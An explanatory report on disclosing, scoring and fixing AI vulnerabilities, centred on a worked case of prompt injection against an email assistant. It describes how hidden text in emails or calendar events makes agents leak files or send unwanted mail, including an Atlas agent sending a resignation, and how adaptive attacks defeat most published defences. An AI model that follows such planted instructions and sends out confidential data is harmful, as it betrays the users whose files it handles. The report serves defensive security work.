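Spring and colleagues also applied the CVE rules of the time and found that gradient descent qualified for an identifier. Several of them, and some CERT/CC analysts, still felt it was a type of weakness, like "buffer overflow", rather than a vulnerability. One reason was that many organisations require their staff to fix everything that has an identifier, and gradient descent could not be fixed. The paper makes no recommendation either way.

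Its examples are image classifiers, but the main difficulty also applies to language models. If David C is right about prompt injection, an identifier for "language models follow hidden instructions" would stay open indefinitely and apply to nearly every product. The thought experiment also suggests that more specific identifiers are more useful, because they can come with more specific advice. CNAs have mostly issued identifiers at the level of individual products, which is one step narrower than Spring and colleagues proposed.

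### Who should get an identifier

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, leave a lot to judgement. They define a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", which is broad enough to include a model's behaviour. CNAs should agree with a supplier who decides that its own product has a vulnerability. Getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A product that someone has altered to make it malicious may count. In *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a We Speak CVE podcast about an earlier version, members of the CVE Board, which approves the rules, explained that the process of assigning CVE IDs is meant to be neutral between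 technologies, including AI.

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that models should almost never receive CVE identifiers. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer is nearly always no, because the usual attacks work on all models and an identifier would only repeat what everyone knows. It compares these attacks to SQL injection, where the fault lies with the application that passes on a dangerous query, not with the database. Its one exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because the resulting weights are a distinct object that people can track and remove.

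David C's objection that only SQL injection has a reliable cure applies to the SQL comparison. The best reply to NVIDIA, though, is that suppliers do sometimes repair models. Spring and colleagues cite a 2019 vulnerability in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models. They also point out that people can keep using a downloaded model for years. If the supplier releases safer weights, those people need some way to find out, which is what CVE identifiers are for. NVIDIA could fairly answer that Apple's identifier was for a product that customers could update. Its position seems right for hosted models, which only the supplier can change, but less convincing for weights that anyone can download.

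The CVE Program's own AI working group takes a different view of which AI vulnerabilities should get identifiers. Minutes from October 2025 (CVE Board, 2025) describe a draft playbook on this question and report the group's view that most problems arise in applications of models. Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, gives a second-hand account of the group's early conclusions. A prompt injection that only evades detection would generally get no identifier, but one that causes a recognised security failure, such as exposing personal data, could get one.

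This fits the rule on imperfect detection, but whether an injection gets an identifier can depend on the product. Hidden text that slips past a filter might produce a rude answer in a chatbot with no tools, while the same bypass in the email assistant could send out the payroll file. If the chatbot's maker finds the bypass and it gets no identifier, the email assistant's maker may not hear of it until someone has demonstrated the worse result. But filters fail so often that recording every bypass would make the catalogue hard to use. The group's distinction is workable if filter suppliers warn their customers about bypasses directly.

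Some odd borderline cases will still arise. A November 2026 record covers OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product whose users could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. Whether this breaks a security guarantee depends on whether the maker had good reason to treat the system prompt as secret.

Others prefer a separate system for model flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, which would include bias as well as security problems. They argue that ordinary disclosure suits models poorly because everybody expects a model to make mistakes. An easy, repeatable way around a spam filter is worth reporting, but a single email that gets through is not. Under their system, suppliers would document what each model is for, check reports automatically where possible,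 and send disputes to an independent panel. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established disclosure practice and AI security, similarly calls for an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents.

Getting people to use a new register is difficult. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that building on existing infrastructure is the fastest way to get new standards adopted. Spring and colleagues give a reason to agree. When US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean those in the national database, which requires a CVE identifier. A flaw listed only in a new register might therefore not oblige anyone to act. A separate register makes most sense for problems the CVE Program would never accept, such as bias, and least sense for attacks like the one on the email assistant.

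These disputes have a limited effect on the assistant's maker, because under every approach except a completely separate register, a tested attack that takes a customer's confidential files could qualify for an identifier, which would apply to the assistant.

### More reports, and more bad ones

CNAs published 48,171 CVE records in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they had published another 18,247 by mid-April 2026, 28 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. Forecasts for the whole of 2026 ranged from about 50,000 (FIRST, an association of incident response teams) to 70,135 (the analyst Jerry Gamblin).

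These figures probably understate the extra work, because a report has to pass human review before it becomes a record. At the July forum, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They complained of duplicates, false positives and reports citing files or functions that did not exist. Some companies received outside reports of vulnerabilities they had found themselves months earlier. Several participants noted that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that wrong reports now often looked professional, so staff can no longer use bad writing as a warning sign. Many said the result was backlogs and burnout. Open-source maintainers in particular tended to report that automation had saved them little manual work.

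The CVE Program's notes from the forum are good evidence that checking reports has become a bottleneck for many teams, but they don't measure how many reports are false or duplicates. The participants had also chosen to attend a forum on this subject, and the organisers called the survey a beta test. A minority of participants had seen no meaningful change, and some thought recent reports had better evidence than earlier ones. Many said AI helped them reproduce problems and draft records, and one company described using it to write fixes.

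Gamblin told the forum that talk of a "vulnpocalypse" was mistaken. The catalogue is growing partly because more organisations are looking for vulnerabilities and documenting them, and only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities ever need urgent action. This is a reasonable view of the risk, but a bigger catalogue still means more work for whoever has to read every entry to find that small fraction.

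The CVE Program is also trying to improve reports at the source. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies that want to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they find in other people's software. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, check for duplicates, and propose a fix where feasible. If the supplier of the vulnerable product isn't a CNA, the AI company must wait 72 hours so that the supplier can choose another CNA. A company that receives reports can adopt the same conditions. The email assistant's maker might ask every reporter for a working example and the number of attempts it took, and check that any file or function named in the report exists before an engineer reads further.

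### Judging urgency

The most important factor should be whether anyone is already using an attack. Robert Hansen, a security researcher who spoke at the forum, said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Where there is no direct evidence, some companies rely on statistical estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability. For the Claude vulnerabilities that Expel highlighted, these estimates ranged from under 1 to about 30 per cent. A lack of known prompt injection attacks is weak reassurance, though, because a successful one can look like normal use.

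Reach means who could carry out the attack and how many customers it would affect. Drupal rated its chatbot flaw only 10 out of 25, partly because an attack required administrator-level permissions and an unusual site configuration. In contrast, anyone who knows a customer's email address can send the assistant hidden text.

The product's permissions determine what an attacker gains. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) warns about systems that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. The email assistant has all three. Checking for this combination is useful and quick because an engineer can do it from the design, without running tests.

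Repeatability needs more care than it does with ordinary software. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 20, an attacker who emails 100 employees has a better than 99 per cent chance of fooling at least one employee's assistant. A low success rate therefore gives little protection when attempts are easy to repeat. It helps more when each attempt is difficult or risky, for instance because the attacker needs a stolen account or because failures set off an alarm.

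The standard severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), does not include such a rate. It gives each vulnerability a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions about how the attack works and what damage it does. The question closest to repeatability is attack complexity, which can only be "low" or "high". The formula multiplies the exploitability part of the score by 0.77 for low and 0.44 for high.

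Suppose two people score the email assistant's vulnerability. They agree that an attacker can work remotely, needs no account or help from the user, and can steal confidential data but not alter or disable anything. One rates the attack complexity low because anybody can send an email, and thinks the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component to the company's files, which gives a score of 8.6 (high severity). The other rates the complexity high because most attempts fail, and thinks the harm stays within the assistant, which gives 5.9 (medium severity). Both scores are defensible. The attack's success rate could also change the next time the supplier updates its model, even if nobody changes the assistant or its score.

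Experts also disagree in practice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Yet both described an attack that needed no privileges or user interaction. The Kiro Web vulnerability scores 8.8 under version 3.1 of the system and 7.5 under version 4.0. AI-written reports add to the confusion. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that models tend to inflate severity when asked directly for a score, and do better when they assess each question against defined criteria.

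Spring and colleagues prefer Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a method that leads to a decision instead of a number. CISA uses this method, and for Kiro Web it recorded no known exploitation, an attack that could not be automated, and total technical impact. Those three findings would probably help someone decide what to do more than either score would. They don't include an attack success rate, however, so the maker of an AI product has to add its own.

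### The email assistant's ticket

The maker's engineers now check the researcher's report. If they send the hidden text to a test account 40 times and the assistant sends files out 6 times, the measured attack success rate is 15 per cent. Because 40 attempts is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent. Even 7 per cent is higher than the 1 in 20 that made an attack on 100 employees almost certain to work at least once.

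They also search the logs, which go back 90 days, for messages the assistant sent to unfamiliar addresses after reading outside mail. They find none, so nothing has yet triggered the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline.

The maker still rates the problem urgent because anyone can attempt the attack, and the assistant can access confidential files and send email without the user's approval. The same success rate would justify a lower rating if the assistant could only draft replies for the user to check and had no other way to send data out.

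| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Hidden text in an incoming email can make the assistant send company files to an outsider |
| Source | Outside researcher, who is keeping the details private |
| Evidence | 6 successes in 40 attempts on a test account (15 per cent; plausible range 7 to 29 per cent) |
| Where the flaw lies | The model follows instructions in untrusted mail; application code and permissions let it search files and send mail in the same task; filters did not stop it |
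| Who controls those parts | Model supplier: weights and its own filters. Product maker: application code, system prompt, its own filters and tool permissions |
| Known attacks | None in 90 days of logs; no earlier logs exist |
| Reach | Anyone who can email a customer; every customer that allows automatic sending |
| What an attacker gains | Any indexed file that the targeted user may open |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 5.9 to 8.6, depending on judgement; not used to set priority |
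| Closest known case | EchoLeak |
| CVE identifier | Ask a CNA for one for the assistant; report the model's behaviour to the supplier separately |
| Legal reporting | Not required so far; reassess at once if the logs show an attack |
| Priority | Urgent |
| Immediate step | Hold all outgoing mail for the user's approval |
| Still to decide | Which parts to change, and what attack success rate would be low enough to close the ticket |

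## Choosing a fix: code, permissions, filters, prompts or retraining

The email assistant's maker could respond to the urgent ticket by changing the application code, the tool permissions, the filters, the system prompt or, with the supplier's help, the model's weights. Some changes take much longer than others, and only some still work once an attacker knows about them. Code and permissions are the safest to rely on against prompt injection, because they can limit the damage after an attacker has fooled the model.

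The speeds in the table are rough.

| Fix | Who can make it | Speed | Main cost | How it usually fails | Patch or mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Product maker, or a library's developers | Hours for a simple flaw, months for a complicated one | Engineers' time | Another route through the code stays open | Patch, if the flaw is in the code |
| Permissions | Product maker; sometimes the customer | Often within a day | Lost features and extra clicks | The maker forgets a way out, or users approve without reading | Mitigation for the model; can be a patch for the product |
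| Filters | Whoever runs the filter | About a day to retrain a small one, plus a release review | False alarms | New wording gets through | Mitigation |
| Prompts | Product maker | Minutes to write, longer to test | Some legitimate requests fail | The attacker's text outweighs the warning | Mitigation |
| Retraining | Whoever holds the weights | Usually the slowest | Computing power and a full round of tests | Attacks differ from those in training | Mitigation |

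### Code

When the flaw is in ordinary code, as it was in the Drupal chatbot and the ChatGPT preview feature, a normal patch fixes it. A simple patch can take hours, but Microsoft took months to fix EchoLeak, which involved several parts of the product.

If the flaw is in a library, the product maker usually has to wait for the library's developers to fix it. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) drew on 854 machine-learning code repositories and found dense clusters of vulnerabilities around certain libraries and model hubs (sites that distribute models) that lacked effective ways to track problems or pass patches on. Many of the flaws were familiar, such as buffer overflows and poor input checking. A product maker that depends on such a library may have to write the patch itself or switch to another library.

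Engineers can also enforce rules around a model in code. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for its office software. Its "deterministic" defences, which don't rely on a model's judgement, include asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up links, and restricting which tools the model can use in sequence. Staff keep the settings in one central system and can change them faster than they could update a model.

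Some of these rules stay effective much longer than others. An attacker can get around a block on a known malicious phrase just by rewording it. Rewording doesn't help against code that blocks all outgoing messages after the assistant has read a stranger's email and searched the company's files.

### Permissions

That last rule limits permissions, and it can hold even when an attacker's hidden text succeeds in manipulating the model. The email assistant's model can only output a request to use the mail tool, and the application code decides whether to carry it out. If the code refuses, the attacker gets no files, even if the attack success rate against the model rises from 15 to 100 per cent.

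Willison warns that an AI product is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and the ability to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term also used in *Surviving the Perfect Storm*, a collection of resources on AI security. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. For an email assistant, the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict, since an assistant that can't read incoming mail or company files isn't much use.

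The limit has to be in the code, because a line in the system prompt telling the model never to send files is only more text, which the attacker's text may override. The limit also has to cover every way the model can send data out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden text could make Google's Gemini models leak private information through a calendar event as well as an email. Restricting only the email tool would have left the calendar open. The pop-up flaw that defeated OpenAI's Lockdown Mode was the same kind of gap.

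OpenAI also limits what its agent can do in Atlas, a web browser in which the agent clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the agent asks for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. Fortune (2025) also described a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a Watch Mode that helps users stay aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. Logged-out mode gives the strongest protection, because the agent can't read mail in an account it isn't signed in to. Confirmation depends on the user's attention, and someone who approves 50 dull replies a day may well start approving them without reading.

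The burden of these limits falls mostly on users, who lose features and have to click more. Limits on sending also don't stop hidden text from influencing what the user reads, so the assistant could still describe a fraudulent invoice as genuine.

A permission limit can patch a vulnerability in the product without patching the one in the model. The model still follows hidden instructions, so for the supplier the limit is only a mitigation. But if the product's security policy forbids confidential files from leaving without approval, and the code now enforces this on every route, the limit has patched the product's vulnerability.

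### Filters

The supplier and the product maker can each filter the incoming email, the model's output or both, and can update these filters without changing the main model.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how well such updates work. The researchers doubted that any fixed defence would stop every jailbreak, so they looked at how well a company could block a new kind after seeing only a few examples. They gave each defence a few successful attacks from each of six jailbreak techniques, sometimes just one per technique. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks for each technique, and the researchers used these, along with harmless requests, to update the defence. They tested the updated defence on new attacks of the same kind and on unseen variants, such as the same technique with an extra layer of disguise.

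Retraining the filter worked best of the five defences compared. With one example of each technique, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6 per cent on familiar attacks and 93.6 per cent on unfamiliar variants, across three models. Without the generated examples, the retrained filter let through about 12 per cent of attacks overall, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set. Text-matching rules written by a language model also worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on unfamiliar variants.

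Retraining only slightly increased the number of harmless requests the filter refused. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may be small partly because they trained and tested the filter on harmless requests from the same collection.

The experiment shows that a filter can improve a lot with very little data, but the attack variants were fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated filter. It also assumes that somebody has already noticed the attack. Peng and colleagues think rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, giving the company time to react. The email assistant doesn't fit that condition well, because one successful email could expose the payroll file.

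The security company Sangfor has used a similar process to update a small filter model in a commercial product since April 2026 (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). When a new threat gets past the filter, staff confirm it and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples and check them. They keep every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones, and retrain the filter.

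A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. The quoted times don't include discovering the attack or reviewing the release, so the exposure window is longer than a day.

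Sangfor trains each new filter from the original base model, using all the examples it has kept, so staff can discard a bad update by returning to the previous version. It also requires a person to confirm each threat, which makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data. The system handles only single requests and exchanges, so it could miss an attack spread over a long conversation. The main tests used customer traffic and published attacks, and don't show how well the filter would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

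*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a more automated process, in which a filter searches on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, for new jailbreak datasets and research. If the filter's input check misses an attack but its output check catches it, the system saves the attack for a later update. This takes less staff time than Sangfor's approach, but collecting public datasets automatically could let attackers plant misleading ones.

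*DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a filter against an automated attacker that develops new strategies. The filter caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe content on nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't account for safe content blocked by mistake, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100 per cent.

### The cost of false alarms

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless messages than malicious ones. Suppose the email assistant's customers receive 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that detects 90 per cent of attacks stops 90 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, the number of false alarms is

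0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000.

Fewer than 1 in 100 blocked messages are attacks. If staff spent a minute checking each blocked message, they would need about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for even half of the blocked messages to be attacks.

The accuracy of real filters varies a lot. After Sangfor updated its filter to recognise requests for help with gambling, the filter caught 98.9 per cent of the harmful messages in a test and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The test covered only one subject, so the rate across all traffic could be very different. At 1.5 per cent, a service that receives 10 million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 150,000 of them.

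Anthropic has reported much lower figures for filters that stop people from extracting dangerous information from its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later version refused 0.05 per cent of real requests and added 3.5 per cent to computing costs. At that refusal rate, the filter would block 5,000 of the 10 million messages. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate could be even lower. These filters do a different job from the email assistant's filter, so the assistant's maker can't assume it would perform as well.

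A product maker can also limit the disruption from false alarms. When the filter flags an email, the assistant could still summarise it but lose access to its tools for that task, which many users would hardly notice. The filter could also check only risky actions. If 1 message in 100 leads the assistant to send something, screening only those 100,000 actions at the same error rate would produce about 100 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

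### Prompts

The quickest fix to write is a change to the system prompt or to how the code arranges the model's input. The product maker might add a warning not to follow instructions found in emails, or mark where untrusted text begins and ends. It can do this without the supplier's help, and the only running cost is for processing a slightly longer input. But these changes reduce the risk without removing it, and often reduce it only slightly.

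Small differences between defences of this kind can matter a great deal. Of the first four that Shi and colleagues tried on Gemini 2.0, three helped only slightly. The fourth put a warning not to reveal private information after the untrusted text instead of before it. In the calendar test, an automated attack that adapted to this warning succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against the undefended model.

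That is a large improvement for a short piece of text, but the warning could stop the assistant from doing what the user wants, such as giving a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning would work less well against more complicated attacks than in their simple test, where the attacker needed just one extra action.

### Retraining

Retraining is meant to make the model better at ignoring a stranger's instructions. The email assistant's maker has to ask the model's supplier to do this, and each round needs new training data, computing power and tests for side effects.

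For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind's researchers began with a wide range of conversations in which the model used tools such as email and calendars. Automated attackers then searched for hidden text that would make the model leak private information. For each successful attack, the researchers generated a response in which the model ignored the hidden text and carried on with the user's task, then trained the model on these responses.

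On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent with the new model. When three automated attackers could adapt to the new model, their average success rate across two scenarios fell only from about 89 to 42 per cent. The strongest attacker still succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time in the calendar scenario, whose tool the researchers had left out of the training data. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests. They saw no noticeable loss of general ability. They tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

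OpenAI built a continuous loop for testing Atlas, using a language model trained to act as an attacker and learn from its own successes and failures. The attacker could try an attack in a simulator and see the reasoning of Atlas's agent, which outsiders can't see. In one attack, it planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

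OpenAI then trained the agent against newly found attacks, focusing on those that still worked, and had released an updated model to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025. Staff also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the model's safety instructions and safeguards outside the model. When they see real attackers using a technique, they can add it to the same loop.

OpenAI's account includes neither attack success rates for the old and new models nor the time the loop took, so it is better evidence that the process exists than that it works. OpenAI doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully solved. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

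OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an automated attacker trained alongside the models it attacked, so it had to find new attacks as they improved. In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports that the model resisted more than 97 per cent of indirect injections, which arrive in material such as web pages, on several tests. OpenAI found no loss of normal abilities.

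The 0.05 per cent figure is impressive, but the attacker in that test, GPT-Red, also supplied attacks for the model's training. Another attacker might look for weaknesses that GPT-Red never tries. Few companies could repeat the work, because OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs.

Google has also continued to retrain Gemini. Gavish reports, without giving numbers, that attacks now succeed less often and that the model remains as efficient in routine use. Repeated retraining can weaken a model's resistance to older attacks. *COPA* (2026) proposes mixing old examples into each new round, giving priority to those the model still handles badly.

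### Attackers who know the defence

A fix that blocks known attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, tailored to each defence. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

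| Type of defence | Number tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3 | Success rates above 95 per cent |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | Success rates of 96 to 100 per cent |
| Filters | 4 | Above 90 per cent for three, 71 per cent for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | One failed in every case; 95 per cent for the other when the attacker knew how it worked |

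The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario they tried. In a smaller comparison, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

These results are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues allowed the attackers plenty of computing power, and their automated attack on filters used the filter's confidence scores, which a real attacker often can't see. But the conditions are plausible for a commercial product. Someone who buys an account for the email assistant can send it test emails in private and keep changing the wording until one works. The table can't show which type of defence is best, because the defences faced different tests.

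The results for retraining apply most clearly to models trained on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful resistance. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is closer to this, so GPT-5.6 may hold up better than the three trained defences in the table. However, its low failure rate against GPT-Red doesn't establish how well it would resist a determined outsider.

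All 12 defences were designed either to stop the model from being fooled or to detect when it had been. The results suggest that a product maker should assume some attacks will get past its prompts, its filters and the model's training. They aren't evidence against permission limits, because none of the defences worked by simply removing the model's access to data or tools.

### Combining defences

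Google and OpenAI both use several layers of defence, hoping that an attack that gets past one will fail at another. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both, so the misses are unlikely to be independent. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not solve the problem, although they still consider filters useful against less sophisticated attacks. More filters also cause more false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly block a different 0.1 per cent of harmless mail would together block about 20,000 of the 10 million messages.

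Combining different kinds of defence may work better than using one alone. In the Gemini calendar test, the strongest attacker succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time against the retrained model, but only 6.2 per cent with the researchers' warning in the prompt. The same warning cut the rate to 10.8 per cent on the older model, so most of the protection in this test seems to have come from the prompt rather than the retraining. Generalising from one scenario, with a warning written to suit it, would be risky.

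Defences can also interfere with each other. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 machine-learning defences and tested 11 of them in more than 700 combinations. The interactions depended on the stage at which a defence was applied and on the order of defences within a stage. The tests used a small image classifier, so the findings may not carry over to language models. But a similar problem could easily arise in the email assistant. A filter that rewrites suspicious passages might also delete the markers the model uses to identify text from a stranger.

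Testing each defence separately would miss that mistake. Google runs simulated attacks on whole applications, such as Gmail, with and without a new defence, which shows whether the defence helps once everything else is in place.

### What the email assistant's maker should do

As an immediate step, the maker has already chosen to hold all outgoing mail for the user's approval. This is a good choice because its own engineers can make the change quickly and the fix doesn't rely on recognising the attack. The maker should also block other ways for data to leave, including calendar invitations and links or images that load from outside addresses. The approval screen should list the recipient and any files the assistant opened, using the application's own records, because the hidden text could influence a summary written by the model.

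Customers bought the assistant partly to avoid approving routine replies, so the best long-term fix is to separate automatic replies from access to private material. When the assistant replies automatically, the code should give the model only the email it is answering, with no access to other mail or company files, and let it reply only to the sender. Hidden text in the email might still cause a foolish reply, but the model would have no confidential files to reveal. When a reply needs the company's files, the assistant can search them and write a draft, but the user must approve it before it is sent.

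With this fix, the assistant could no longer answer a supplier's question about an order by itself if the answer was in the company's files. Some customers will find that annoying, but the alternative is to let a single task combine a stranger's email, confidential files and a way to send data out unsupervised.

The maker can add a warning to the prompt and a filter that withdraws the assistant's tools when it flags an email. The maker should also ask the supplier to train the model against this kind of attack. All three would make successful attacks rarer, including attacks meant to mislead the user rather than steal files.

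A company shouldn't relax its AI product's permission limits just because the supplier reports that a new model resists attacks much better. Suppose the attack success rate fell from 15 per cent to 0.05 per cent, the best figure that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 10,000 emails would still have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

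The permission limits also make it easier to decide when to close the ticket. In a test, engineers can replace the model with a simple program that always does what the attacker wants, then check whether the code lets any confidential file leave without approval. They don't need to estimate an attack success rate, because a single leaked file means the fix has failed.

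## Testing an updated model before release

The email assistant's maker can check its new permission limits without a real model, but the rest of the update is harder to test. Suppose the supplier agrees to train its model against hidden instructions and offers a new version some weeks later. The new model might resist the instructions in the researcher's email but follow others that the old model ignored, or it might write worse replies. Because outputs vary from run to run, a few trials aren't enough to rule out either problem.

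### Why an update can undo an earlier fix

All of a model's behaviours share the same weights, so training that improves one of them can make another worse. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges the weights in whichever direction most quickly reduces the model's errors on the training examples. Call the error on the new examples *L*<sub>new</sub> and the error on an old attack *L*<sub>old</sub>. Each has a gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which that error rises fastest. If η is a small number that sets the size of each step, one step changes the error on the old attack by approximately

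−η (∇*L*<sub>old</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>new</sub>).

When the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the step reduces both errors. When they conflict, the product is negative, and the model gets worse at resisting the old attack as it gets better at the new task. Nothing in training corrects this unless the examples include the old attack, which is why the COPA proposal mixes old examples into each new round.

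Harmless training data can make a model less secure. Suppose customers complain that the assistant ignores lists of instructions they have pasted into forwarded emails, and the supplier trains the model to follow such lists. The model may then treat hidden text in a stranger's email the same way, so the training could make prompt injection easier. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model, meaning it continues training the model on its own data, runs the same risk.

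Updates don't always cause regressions. Google's researchers saw no noticeable loss of general ability after training Gemini against prompt injection, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps. But two later OpenAI models got worse in some respects. An update's purpose doesn't reliably predict its side effects, so developers have to compare the old and new versions directly.

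### Counting what an update breaks

An overall score can hide regressions. A negative flip is a test item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Suppose the maker gives both models the same 1,000 ordinary tasks, such as drafting a reply or finding a document:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
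| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, yet 3 per cent of the tasks break. The score still goes up because the update repairs another 4 per cent. In general,

new accuracy = old accuracy − share broken + share repaired,

so nobody can work out the negative flips from the two accuracy figures alone. With scores of 95 and 96 per cent, the share broken could be anything from 0 to 4 per cent.

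Customers are likely to notice the 30 broken tasks more than the 40 repaired ones. They have learned what the assistant does well and have probably stopped checking that work closely. In a security test, a negative flip means an attack the old model resisted now succeeds.

The one-point gain in this example may also be luck. If the update were equally likely to break or repair a task, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur about 28 per cent of the time.

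Some apparent flips are also due to chance. If a model handles a task correctly nine times in ten, two runs of the same model will show a negative flip 9 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1). The maker should therefore run the old model twice and count the negative flips between the runs. Only flips beyond that rate are evidence against the new model.

Suppliers can train a new model to make fewer errors on tasks the previous model got right. Apple's *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to make the new model more compatible with the previous one. In classification tests, this produced 40 per cent fewer of these errors, known as negative flips, than an ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and 39 per cent fewer for an update of Vicuna, another language model. Accuracy on those updates also rose by up to 7 per cent.

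The method worked less well when the old and new models were very different. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it reduced negative flips in classification by only 1 to 5 per cent. On maths questions, where Phi 1 answered 3.4 per cent correctly, the reduction was 2 per cent and accuracy fell. This makes some sense, since Phi 1 had few correct answers to preserve.

These results come from models that are small by current standards, and the tests measured ordinary tasks, not resistance to attack. Even a 40 per cent reduction would leave 18 of the 30 broken tasks in the example. The email assistant's maker can't use the method on a rented model, but it can ask the supplier how many negative flips the supplier found.

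### Building the test suite

Booth and colleagues suggest automating tests where possible so that a company can repeat them as regression tests. They recommend relying mainly on automation for ongoing checks and bringing in people as needed. For the email assistant, the test suite needs to include old attacks, new attacks and ordinary tasks.

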